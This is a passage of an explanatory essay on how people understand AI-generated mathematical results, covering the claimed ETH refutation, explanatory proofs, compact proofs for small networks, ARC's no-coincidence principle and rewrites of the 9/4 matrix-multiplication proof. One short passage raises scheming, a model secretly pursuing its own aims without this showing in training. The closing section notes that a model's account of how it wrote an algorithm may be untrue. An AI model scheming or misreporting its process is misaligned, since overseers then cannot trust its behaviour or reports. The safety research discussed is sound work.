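2^O(n (log log n)² / √(log n)).

The exponent in the Lean theorem also falls below cn for every positive c, so the theorem is enough to refute ETH. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that OpenAI's notes on the Lean code do not claim the sharper bound. The formal proof describes an explicit machine and shows that it needs at most polynomial tape space in the length of the formula. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result,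 apart from the weaker bound.

Dias and Lima (2026) explain in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* that the manuscript contains two algorithms. The one in the main text has the squared factor, and the one in an appendix, which contracts networks, has the single factor. A reader has to rely on the prose proof for the sharper bound, though Anthropic's separate algorithm reaches the same exponent.

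Other derivations of the refutation soon followed. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) derived the refutation, but not the full bound, from a general theory of tensors. Cook (2026) reported a simpler derivation within a month in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

### Where the algorithm overtakes brute force

The difference between log log n and its square looks minor, but it has a huge effect on the crossover point. Suppose that the hidden constant is 1, that all logarithms have base 2, and that we can ignore the polynomial factor. The manuscript's bound is then smaller than 2^n whenever

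log log n < √(log n).

With x = log n, the condition is log x < √x. The two sides are equal at x = 4, where both are 2, and at x = 16, where both are 4. In between, log x is larger. The bound therefore beats 2^n only when n is below 2^4 = 16 or above 2^16 = 65,536.

The formalized bound is smaller than 2^n when (log x)² < √x. If y = log x, then √x = 2^(y/2), and taking logarithms of both sides gives 4 log y < y. Both sides equal 16 at y = 16, where x = 2^16 = 65,536 and n = 2^65536, a number with 19,729 digits. Apart from values of n up to 5, the formalized bound is smaller than 2^n only when n is above that number.

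The manuscript's bound is of no practical use, even at sizes where it is lower than 2^n. For 100,000 variables, it is about 2^99,500 steps instead of 2^100,000. It is lower than 1.31^n only above roughly 2^550 variables.

The real constants are not 1, so these figures only illustrate how sensitive the crossover is. Dias and Lima treat the constant as unknown and find that the manuscript's bound is smaller than 2^n beyond about 10^32 variables if the constant is 2, and beyond 10^126 if it is 3. Their figures match a calculation with natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, a constant of 2 puts the crossover at 2^256, or about 10^77, variables.

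They also worked out the constants in the proof. With few clauses per variable, the proof guarantees a bound below 2^n only when the number of variables and clauses exceeds 2^(10^9). Majdoddin, who wrote his paper with Claude models, estimated the input sizes at which Anthropic's algorithm becomes faster than the best known methods, then improved the algorithm to lower them.

| Bound for 3-SAT | Compared with | Crossover |
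|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's manuscript, constant 1 and base 2 | 2^n | 65,536 variables |
| OpenAI's Lean proof, constant 1 and base 2 | 2^n | 2^65536 variables |
| OpenAI's manuscript, constants from the proof, few clauses per variable | 2^n | more than 2^(10^9) variables and clauses |
| Anthropic's algorithm | best known methods | about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables |
| Anthropic's algorithm with Majdoddin's improvements | best known methods | about 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |

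Better constants alone will not make this kind of algorithm useful. For it to beat the best known methods on general formulas, its exponent per wire has to fall to around 1/10,000. If the exponent shrinks like 1/√(log K), log K has to be around 100 million. Majdoddin proved, in a simplified cost model, that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can win with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. OpenAI's algorithm is outside that class, but he estimates that it would need even more variables to win.

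Szeider examined what OpenAI's algorithms would do when run. With the manuscript's own settings, the main algorithm tries every choice when there are fewer than 2^(10^10) variables, and the one in the appendix does so below 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large. Timing these programs would therefore measure only the running time of exhaustive search and give no evidence of the bound that the proof establishes.

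### What survives the refutation

The algorithm doesn't make other hard problems easy. Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that translating a problem such as the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new method gains nothing. The refutation removes the justification for the lower bounds derived from the hypothesis but doesn't show that they are false, and many may still be true.

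*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing such results on an older conjecture. In 1990, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured that no algorithm solves satisfiability problems in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0, where L is the length of the formula. This would rule out an exponent such as L^0.99. The new algorithms are much slower than that, because their exponent, n log log n / √(log n), eventually exceeds n^0.99.

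Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds proved under ETH also hold under this older conjecture, with a slightly smaller exponent. One example is planar 3-SAT, where the diagram connecting variables and clauses has no crossing lines. ETH rules out any algorithm for it whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than √n, and the older conjecture still rules out an exponent of n^0.49.

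## What would count as knowing why an algorithm works?

A reader can check every line of a proof that an algorithm is correct and fast and still not see why the algorithm works. The same happens with proofs of ordinary theorems, and philosophers of mathematics have tried for decades to say what makes some proofs explanatory.

### Adding up odd numbers

The first n odd numbers add up to n². For n = 4, for example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Anyone can confirm this beyond reasonable doubt for every n up to 100 by doing 100 sums. But the sums don't show what odd numbers have to do with squares, and they don't cover n = 101.

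Induction proves that the first n odd numbers add up to n² for every n. The claim is true for n = 1. If it is true for n, adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)², so it is also true for n + 1. But D’Alessandro, in *Explanation in Mathematics*, finds that moving the symbols around gives no clue about why squares appear.

He contrasts it with a picture of nested squares. In the version below, each digit stands for a dot and shows at which step we add it:

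```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

The first step adds one dot, the second adds three and the third adds five. To enlarge a square from side n to side n + 1, we add n dots along one side, n along an adjacent side and one in the corner, which makes 2n + 1. Adding the next odd number therefore always produces the next square.

Not everyone agrees that the induction proof explains less. Some philosophers think induction explains facts about whole numbers very well, because counting up by one defines those numbers. Marc Lange argues that induction never explains, because a proof could also start at n = 5 and work both up and down. The cases n = 1 and n = 5 would then, he argues, each help explain the other. Alan Baker replies that the two-way proof is more fragmented and may explain less than the usual one.

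### What makes a proof explain

Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof relies on a characterizing property, one that distinguishes the object in the theorem from others in the same family. Weber and Verhoeven (2002), in *Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics*, add that, on Steiner's account, it must be evident that the result depends on this property. Replacing the object with another from the family should then turn the proof into a proof of a related theorem. The nested squares fit this account well. If we use cubes instead, the layers contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 dots, and the first n layers add up to n³. The 100 sums can't be adapted in this way.

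Steiner never defined what a family is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation*, critics also found a proof in real analysis that mathematicians regard as explanatory but that does not fit his account.

Philip Kitcher looked at whole bodies of knowledge instead of single proofs. On his view, we understand more when we can derive many facts from a few patterns of argument. The trick of adding layers is such a pattern, since it works for both squares and cubes. However, when Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu applied Kitcher's theory to three ways of proving theorems in one area of algebra, the results contradicted the judgments of mathematicians in that area.

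Lange doubts that all explanatory proofs have something in common, but he thinks many explain a striking symmetry by tracing it to a symmetry in the problem. For example, the equation x² − 2x + 5 = 0 has the solutions 1 + 2i and 1 − 2i. Non-real solutions always come in pairs like this when the coefficients are real numbers. We can prove this by rearranging formulas, but for Lange the reason is that the rules of complex arithmetic stay the same if we replace i with −i everywhere. The replacement leaves the equation unchanged, so it must turn solutions into solutions. Critics question whether this is a symmetry.

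Other philosophers say that we explain something by showing what would have happened if something else had been different. This works well in science. Cutting off the oxygen puts out a fire and cutting off the nitrogen does not, so oxygen is part of the reason the fire burns. The idea is harder to apply in mathematics, because nobody can make 7 an even number and see what changes. Algorithms are easier, since we can change a line of code and run the program again.

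### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the theorem to 1,834 cases, which took a computer more than a month to check. No person could survey the whole proof. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded in 1979 that we know the theorem, but only in the way we know the result of an experiment, because we have to assume that carefully written programs are reliable.

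Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, side with Tyler Burge's reply that mathematicians rely on memory during a long proof, but their proofs don't include the premise that memory is reliable. Appel and Haken's program played a similar role, because they knew exactly what it was doing at each step and it carried out their own reasoning. A language model is different because nobody can follow its reasoning in this way. Duede and Davey argue that its output alone is at best evidence based on a good track record. But if a proof checker whose workings people understand accepts the model's proof, people can have mathematical knowledge even if they understand neither the model nor the proof.

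By this argument, people can know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true from its 13-million-line Lean proof. They lose that entitlement if they learn of a relevant fault in the checker, so the kernel bugs of 2026 are a problem for this kind of knowledge until somebody fixes them and rechecks the proof. But Burge's argument is only about knowing that a theorem is true. The graph theorist Paul Seymour accepts the four-colour theorem and still wants to know the "real" reason for it, meaning what about flat maps makes four colours enough.

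### Testing an explanation of an algorithm

These accounts suggest three tests for an explanation: whether it predicts which changes will break the algorithm, whether it extends to new cases, and whether it is much shorter than a check of every input.

For binary search, a good explanation is that the list is in order, so one comparison shows which part of the range cannot contain the position we want. This predicts that the program can fail if we shuffle the list. It also predicts that any position from lo to hi − 1 will work in place of the midpoint, because the comparison still rules out part of the range. If we always choose lo, the answers stay right, but the program checks the items one by one and becomes as slow as linear search. The explanation therefore separates what makes binary search correct from what makes it fast.

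The explanation also applies to problems without a list. If a program worked in January and fails in December, and every version since the fault first appeared has contained it, a programmer can find the first faulty version by repeatedly testing the middle version and discarding half of the range. The explanation also fits in one sentence, whereas the number of lists one could check is unlimited.

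An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. The induction proof about odd numbers is short and covers every n, but D'Alessandro finds it unilluminating. Correct predictions about the effects of changes are weak evidence for an explanation if a wrong explanation would lead to the same predictions.

### Compact proofs

A trained neural network is also an algorithm, but its steps depend on thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, that no person chose. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used small networks to measure how much an explanation shortens a proof. They trained 151 networks to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs were few enough to test in full, and the networks got 99.92% of them right on average.

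The researchers then looked for ways to prove a minimum accuracy with less work. Each proof consists of a program that calculates the minimum from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that the program never overstates any network's accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs.

Each network divides its attention among the four numbers and then copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention.

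The first shortcut relies on attention working like a weighted average. If a network gives the right answer for certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also give the right answer for lists that mix those numbers, so the program has far fewer cases to check. Shorter proofs also use the networks' particular method. Since attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, the program can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them.

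| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the weighted average | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Better understanding thus made much shorter proofs possible, but the shorter proofs guaranteed less. Understanding also improved the guarantee for proofs of about the same length. The shortest proof in the table separates the part of a calculation that varies a lot from the part that hardly varies. Without this step, the proof takes about as many operations but guarantees only 34.9%. Proofs that used a simplified description of attention also gave better guarantees for networks that the description fitted more closely.

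The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Any simple description of a network leaves out small irregularities in its weights. Their combined effect in the real network is small, but a proof that doesn't account for how they interact has to allow for the worst case, in which they reinforce one another. When the researchers simplified each part of the attention calculation separately, the error the proof had to allow for became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors stay small.

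Other researchers have used compact proofs to choose between explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied 100 networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had given different explanations of how such networks work, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either. A proof based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

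The new proof guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks. When the researchers examined these networks, they found that many did not work in the way they had described. But a failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the researchers may have made overly pessimistic assumptions when they turned the explanation into a proof.

Wu and colleagues also found that an explanation's successful predictions about changes to a network can mislead. One of the earlier teams had altered parts of a network and observed the effects that its explanation predicted. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network for which that explanation could not be true, and saw effects in the same direction.

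In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues examined networks that add two numbers modulo 59. These networks represent numbers as waves, and one layer doubles their frequency. Earlier researchers had established this only by running the layer on every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in the layer contributes the area of one thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve. The formula for that area contains the doubled frequency.

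This let them prove an upper limit on the layer's error without trying every pair of numbers. In their main network, the proved limits on the relative error were between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency, while the real errors were 3% to 5%. A limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real. The limits are still more than ten times the real errors because they could not work out how errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel.

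Researchers have written these proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the key bottleneck for larger networks. It explores getting the proof from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity of the first as a combination of simpler features. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), proofs of this kind still worked only on small models as of August. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) scales to pretrained language models by limiting its guarantees about a mechanism to small changes in one particular input.

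### The no-coincidence principle

If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find a reason. Timothy Gowers has proposed the general principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, turned this into a precise conjecture in its 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

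The conjecture is about reversible circuits. These consist of simple gates whose effects can always be undone, so different inputs give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. C has the surprising property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a checker V, which runs in polynomial time and reads both the circuit and a piece of advice, such that:

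- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept

To see why P is surprising, take n = 10. About a million inputs (2^20) end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of their outputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros too, so we expect about 1,024 that do. The chance of finding none is around 1 in 10^445. For general n, it is

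(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

Some circuits have property P anyway, for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit always turns zeros at the end of the input into ones. ARC believes that every circuit with property P has some structure that explains why it does, and that the advice can describe this structure briefly.

An earlier version of the conjecture was about circuits that always output 1. ARC abandoned it partly because a checker could run the circuit on a few random inputs without needing an explanation. Random testing doesn't work for property P when n is large, because a circuit could violate P on so few inputs that the tests would miss them all.

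If the conjecture said 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to the doubtful claim that NP = co-NP. The weaker version lets V accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. Only 2^n cases matter, and the chance that none of them ends in n zeros is about 37%. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that have the property, and pointing out the unchanged bits may make it accept others that lack it.

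### Heuristic arguments

The advice in ARC's conjecture is therefore a heuristic argument rather than a proof, and it supports an estimate that later information can overturn. Such arguments usually treat quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection. Suppose we roll two dice and multiply the results. Each die averages 3.5, so a first estimate of the average product is 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25. If we then learn that the second die always copies the first, the correct average is (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 + 36)/6, or about 15.2. The first estimate was reasonable given what we knew, but a proof of it would have had to rule out the connection.

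ARC wants to use such arguments to estimate how neural networks behave, especially how often they do something rare and harmful that random tests would usually miss. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work from ARC, describes research in which methods that use a network's internals beat simple sampling. It also states the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that an algorithm that uses a network's structure can estimate anything at least as well as random sampling can.

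The clearest result so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which presents a method for estimating a network's average output without running the network on any samples. In theory and in experiments, the method was substantially more efficient than sampling for simple networks with wide layers and random weights, which had not learned anything. Explaining why a trained network is good at its task is harder. According to 4o4 AI's *Competing with sampling*, ARC describes its progress on trained two-layer networks as preliminary.

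### When there is no short reason

Some coincidences are just luck. Hilton, who works at ARC, gives the example of possibilities that take 10 bits to specify and each have a 1% chance of occurring. There are 1,024 of them, so about ten should occur by chance, and ARC doesn't claim that these ten have a reason. The principle applies only when a coincidence is much too unlikely for the number of alternatives to explain.

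A program from a search loop may score highly just by luck. New tests would usually expose such a program, but a program found by luck can also be correct on every input. A scheme for multiplying four-by-four matrices always works if it satisfies all 4,096 required equations, even if there is no explanation shorter than the equations themselves.

ARC thinks that the no-coincidence conjecture, if true, is probably impossible to prove or refute from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out a circuit that has property P by chance.

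An explanation of good average performance can also leave out what matters most. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises this problem for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Scheming may not affect how well the model does in training, so an explanation could account for the training results without covering it. Requiring the explanation to cover everything else that doesn't affect performance would make the task far too large.

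An explanation that is short for a machine may also be useless to a person. ARC does not aim for explanations that people can understand, because it thinks it is unsafe to assume that the important structures in a network will be intelligible. Its explanations could be as large as the network, as long as an algorithm can use them. Research on compact proofs measures a proof by the number of operations a computer performs, which leaves out how much a reader has to learn first. The proof by Wu and colleagues runs in under a second, but following it takes a fair amount of group theory.

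Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos focus on the reader instead. They suggest that an explanatory proof is likely to draw attention to the important step, organize what the reader knows into a coherent whole, and avoid overloading working memory. By that standard, a longer explanation can be better than a shorter one. The nested squares take up more space than the two lines of algebra, but many people find them easier to understand.

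## What have people learned by reading and rewriting machine-written algorithms?

A machine-written algorithm seldom comes with a good explanation, so people have to work one out from the algorithm itself. They can simplify it, remove a part and see what fails, look for symmetry, extend it to new cases, or re-prove the result with ideas they already know. Reading code written by FunSearch, an early search system, led to a better result.

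### A symmetry in the cap-set code

Because FunSearch wrote programs instead of lists of points, researchers could read how each cap set was constructed. Fawzi's slides show a raw list of points next to a program, simplified by hand by the researchers, that outputs the same list. A pattern that is very hard to see in the list can be obvious in the program.

Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues, who presented FunSearch in *Nature* in 2023, found the most useful pattern while trying to raise the growth rate of cap sets. They looked for admissible sets, which are finite collections of lists of the digits 0, 1 and 2, because a known construction turns a good admissible set into large cap sets in ever higher dimensions. FunSearch found a new admissible set whose lists have 12 digits. The researchers read the program it had written and noticed that the 12 positions fell into four groups of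 three. The set had a symmetry they had not asked for, in which rotating the digits within any group turned every list in the set into another list in the set.

The researchers then restricted FunSearch to sets with this symmetry, which made the search much smaller because choosing one list also determines all its rotations. With 24 digits in eight groups, one choice determines up to 3^8 = 6,561 lists. A symmetric set with 24 digits gave the record growth rate of 2.220^n, up from about 2.218^n for the set with 12 digits.

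The restriction to symmetric sets was risky because the best admissible sets might not be symmetric. The researchers had found a pattern that extended to larger cases but had not shown why symmetric sets should be good.

### From polynomials to matrices

OpenAI's October paper on matrix multiplication proved that the exponent can be brought as close to 9/4 as one likes, but did not give an algorithm that does so. It relied on a theory of Strassen's that assigns numbers to multiplication problems. If these numbers satisfy certain inequalities, a theorem guarantees that a fast algorithm exists.

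Other researchers rewrote the proof within weeks. On 22 October, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explained it as a combination of five ingredients. Shpilka (2026) followed on 27 October with *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 30 October, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave a constructive proof that uses only whole-number arithmetic and ordinary block recursion, as Strassen's method does.

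The proof starts from polynomials because computing their product takes few multiplications. If one polynomial has a coefficients and another has b, multiplying them term by term takes ab multiplications, but a + b − 1 are enough. One evaluates both polynomials at a + b − 1 points, multiplies the two values at each point, and finds the polynomial that passes through the results.

The simplest polynomial products are also matrix products, because multiplying a polynomial with one coefficient by a polynomial with b coefficients is the same as multiplying a number by a row of b numbers. The aim is therefore to turn long polynomial products, which take little computation, into many of these small matrix products.

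Two of the five ingredients account for most of this. A polynomial's length is its number of coefficients. Suppose every product has the same left factor f, of length a.

- **Trading:** two products of f with polynomials of length b can be turned into one with a polynomial of length b + 1 and one with a polynomial of length b − 1.
- **Tripling:** one product of f with a polynomial of length 3b + a − 1 can be turned into three products with polynomials of length b. In one of the three, the right factor and the output swap roles.

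Amanov and colleagues work through a small case. They start with four products in which f and the other factors all have length 2. Each row below lists the lengths of the other factors, and the star marks the product with swapped roles:

```
2  2  2  2
1  3  3  1         trade twice
1  2  4  1         trade once more
1  2  1  1* 1  1   triple the 4
```

One product of length 2 remains for the next round. Each round therefore turns three products of length 2 into five products of length 1, which are matrix products. Repeating this gives an exponent below 2.74, compared with Strassen's 2.81. Longer polynomials lower the exponent towards 9/4.

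### An empty space in a sum

Pass's version shows where the saving comes from. Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial A by six others, P1 to P6, and all seven have length 2. We first form the five combinations P1 − zP2, P2 − zP3 and so on up to P5 − zP6, where z is the variable. We multiply each by A, shift the results and add them up:

A(P1 − zP2) + zA(P2 − zP3) + … + z⁴A(P5 − zP6) = AP1 − z⁵AP6.

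Everything between AP1 and z⁵AP6 cancels. AP1 has terms only up to z², and z⁵AP6 starts at z⁵, so we can read AP1 off the sum. Since we also know AP1 − zAP2, we can work out AP2, then AP3, and so on, which gives us six products from five multiplications.

This isn't a real saving yet, because the combinations are longer than the original polynomials. The five combinations have 15 coefficients in all, whereas the six originals had 12.

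However, the sum has no terms in z³ or z⁴. OpenAI's construction, which Pass isolates and generalises, uses this gap for part of a seventh product, AQ. It multiplies the coefficients of Q by ε, a symbol for a vanishingly small quantity, and adds them to the combinations, at most one to each. They go at a position the combinations already use, so the combinations don't get any longer. The two middle coefficients of AQ land in the gap, where we can read them off and divide by ε. The rest of AQ overlaps with other products, but it is also multiplied by ε, so a standard technique from 1980 can remove it.

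In general, suppose A and the polynomials to be multiplied by it all have length L, and let c = 3L. Then c multiplications give c + 2 outputs, a gain of 1 + 2/c, while the polynomials become longer by a factor of 1 + 3/c. Pass applies the trick in many variables at once and repeats it, which yields any exponent above

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

For large c, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, where the 3 comes from the extra length and the 2 from the extra outputs. The other factor of 3/2 comes from counting variables. If there are 6d variables, each round lengthens the polynomials in all 6d, but shrinks each dimension of the matrices by the gain only about 4d times. Multiplying the two factors gives 9/4. Even c = 10 gives about 2.367, slightly below the earlier record of about 2.371.

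If we remove AQ, the gap is unnecessary, so c only needs to be about 2L. The gain falls to 1 + 1/c and the cost becomes 1 + 2/c. The ratio of the logarithms then approaches 2, and the exponent is (3/2) · 2 = 3, the same as for the schoolbook method, so the whole saving depends on the few coefficients in the gap.

Symmetry matters here too, because swapping the roles of the right factor and the output turns a full product into a middle part like the one in the gap. Every step of the method therefore has a mirror image that produces mostly middle parts and one full product. Pass uses both versions in separate variables and keeps only the outputs that have as many full products as middle parts. These have the same form as the products he started with, so he can apply the method again.

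All these products share the left factor A, but multiplying matrices requires many independent pairs. So Pass packs the different left factors into one polynomial that equals the first factor at 0, the second at 1, and so on. He then evaluates the polynomial at enough points to recover all the products, and each point again has only one left factor.

OpenAI's proof established the exponent of 9/4 without giving an algorithm or explaining why the exponent has that value. After the rewriting, a reader can follow the algorithm's steps and see where the 9/4 comes from. The rewriting has not made the algorithm practical, since Pass calls the finished version "galactic".

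### Why the method stops at 9/4

Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of the same ingredients can do better. Their argument resembles a loop invariant. They assign a number to every multiplication problem so that no ingredient can turn a problem into one with a larger number. The number is r for r separate multiplications and n^(9/4) for multiplying two n-by-n matrices. The ingredients can therefore turn r multiplications into a matrix product only if r is at least n^(9/4).

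The proof also shows that a better method would need a step that breaks this rule. An earlier, more general barrier could not explain why the method's exponent stops at 9/4, because it allowed exponents down to 2.

As Maier points out, the result limits one kind of argument and does not constrain other algorithms. In October, Amanov and colleagues did not know whether their numbers also belonged to Strassen's theory, which would mean that 9/4 is the true exponent. A month later, OpenAI's second paper proved by a different method that the exponent is 9/4.

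Rewriting the proof also extended it. The version by Amanov and colleagues works over every field and, following the work of Przemysław Uznański, also covers matrices that aren't square. The method multiplies an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² matrix in about n⁴ operations, which is close to the minimum because the product has n⁴ entries. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) cites another derivation, by Yuval Filmus, which has its own Lean formalization.

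### A circuit bound inside a matrix paper

Readers can also find results that nobody was looking for. OpenAI's November proof about matrices used the minimum size for list-testing networks only as a tool, but this minimum also settles an old question about ordinary circuits.

In a Boolean circuit, each gate combines one or two bits into a new bit. Researchers have tried since the 1970s to prove that particular tasks need many gates. For testing whether a list contains a repeated item, they could only show that the number of gates must grow at least in proportion to the input's length, though almost everyone expected it to grow faster.

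On 25 November, the day after OpenAI published its paper, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that it implies this, according to WATTBA's *AI-bewijs van OpenAI bevat mogelijk ongemerkt antwoord op vraag uit de jaren* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, also credits Ryan Williams of MIT with the discovery. Also on 25 November, Daniel Weis posted a full derivation and checked it in Lean, building on OpenAI's formalization of the network bound.

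Go Check Yourself converts a circuit with n input bits and s gates into a network with at most n + 3s + 2 nodes. So if every such network needs far more than n nodes, every circuit needs far more than n gates.

The new bound is n multiplied by some power of log n, but the proof doesn't specify which power. If it were 0.01, the extra factor for a billion input bits would be only about 1.03. The bound is still an advance because nobody had proved one that grows faster than n for ordinary circuits and a problem of this kind. Williams says the question had been almost a black hole for research.

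Faisal's headline adds that nobody at OpenAI noticed, which may be too strong. Zamir told reporters that he didn't know whether anyone there had seen the importance of the result, and OpenAI did not comment. The paper includes the step to ordinary circuits in one of its propositions, but doesn't indicate that this proposition might interest people who don't care about matrices. Lean could not have pointed this out, because it checks only whether a lemma is true, not whether people have wanted it for fifty years.

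Some researchers now search the manuscripts for useful parts. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) covers 38 of the 372 groups of results in the October release. An AI system read each group, usually picked out up to three new devices, traced their role in the proof and looked for earlier versions in the literature. Xie then took a lemma from a manuscript about circuits with three layers of gates and combined it with known results to get a lower bound for circuits with any fixed number of layers from three upwards. The proof is to appear in a separate paper.

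The survey does not verify the source proofs. For some groups, the search for earlier work relied partly on the model's existing knowledge, so a device the survey labels as new may be old. Xie reports that the manuscripts sometimes contain rediscovered ideas without citing the earlier work.

### Short results and unreadable papers

A short result can still need explaining. The Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn, say, three numbers into three others. It states that another polynomial map can undo such a map if a certain determinant, which measures how the map stretches small volumes, is the same nonzero number everywhere. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

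Readers can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that it is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The check shows that the formulas work but gives no hint of where they came from, and the same is true of checking AlphaEvolve's 48 products.

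Most of OpenAI's papers have the opposite problem. Some run to 200 pages, and Xie describes arguments with so many parameters and nested limits that a reader may have to trace one idea across many sections. Gasarch (2026) reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that most of the papers, and perhaps all, are hard to read even for experts. Faisal reports that Zamir called the November paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated". Maier finds its structure clear, but thinks specialists will have to judge the long geometric argument at its centre.

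Some readers have asked other models for help. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow had Claude rewrite the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and Gasarch wonders why OpenAI did not do the same before publishing. In *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow mentions that he also had Claude build a webpage for exploring the results in theoretical computer science.

A proof rewritten by a model is easier to start with, but the model can hide a gap or add a mistake. If the original has a Lean proof, a reader can be confident that the theorem is true and use the rewrite only to understand it. Otherwise, the reader has to compare two long texts.

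Understanding the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture took much more than a rewrite. Dana Moshkovitz, who at first found the paper impossible to read, spent weeks on it almost full time. She used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and worked with colleagues including Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture. According to her husband, Aaronson (2026), she probably understood the proof as well as anyone by the end of October, and she had given two whiteboard talks about it.

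### How long explanation takes

The exposition by Amanov and colleagues appeared 16 days after OpenAI released its proof of the 9/4 bound, and Pass's version appeared after 24 days. Only two days after OpenAI announced its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Computational Complexity recommended a simpler proof by Ryan O'Donnell. Shiva Kintali also posted a new proof. Both O'Donnell and Kintali made the task easier by aiming for simplicity instead of the best possible bound.

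People seem to take many times longer to explain the results than models take to produce them. OpenAI's October results took about three hours of computing on average. The famous results may have taken longer. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, reports that OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours for a prominent result in September. These times cannot be compared directly with the dates of the expositions, because a model's computing may be spread over many processors and mathematicians have other work to do.

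A few weeks is fast by the standards of mathematics. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the first complete expositions appeared in 2006. Readers in 2026 had help from AI, and several groups were working on the same proofs at once.

However, only famous results get this much attention. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) admits that he can't write about every breakthrough and covers this one because it bears his name. Xie chose the 38 groups for their prominence, and the survey does not cover the other 334. If those contain a lemma as useful as the one Zamir found, it may go unnoticed for a long time.

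The bias also makes machine-written algorithms look easier to explain than they probably are. A famous theorem attracts the people best able to simplify it, and they publish when they succeed. Someone who spends a month on a manuscript without finding a simpler argument usually has nothing to publish.

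## Can the model that wrote an algorithm explain it?

Readers who can't work out an algorithm themselves can ask the model that wrote it why the algorithm works or how the model came to write it. A model can correctly explain why an algorithm works and still be wrong about how it came to write it.

A model that has written a binary search might explain that, because the list is in order, one comparison rules out part of the range. That explanation is correct no matter who gives it, and readers can test it by shuffling the list. If the model adds that it first considered checking every item but rejected this as too slow, that may be untrue. The model may have repeated code that is common in its training data, and readers can't tell from the program whether it did.

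### Walkthroughs written afterwards

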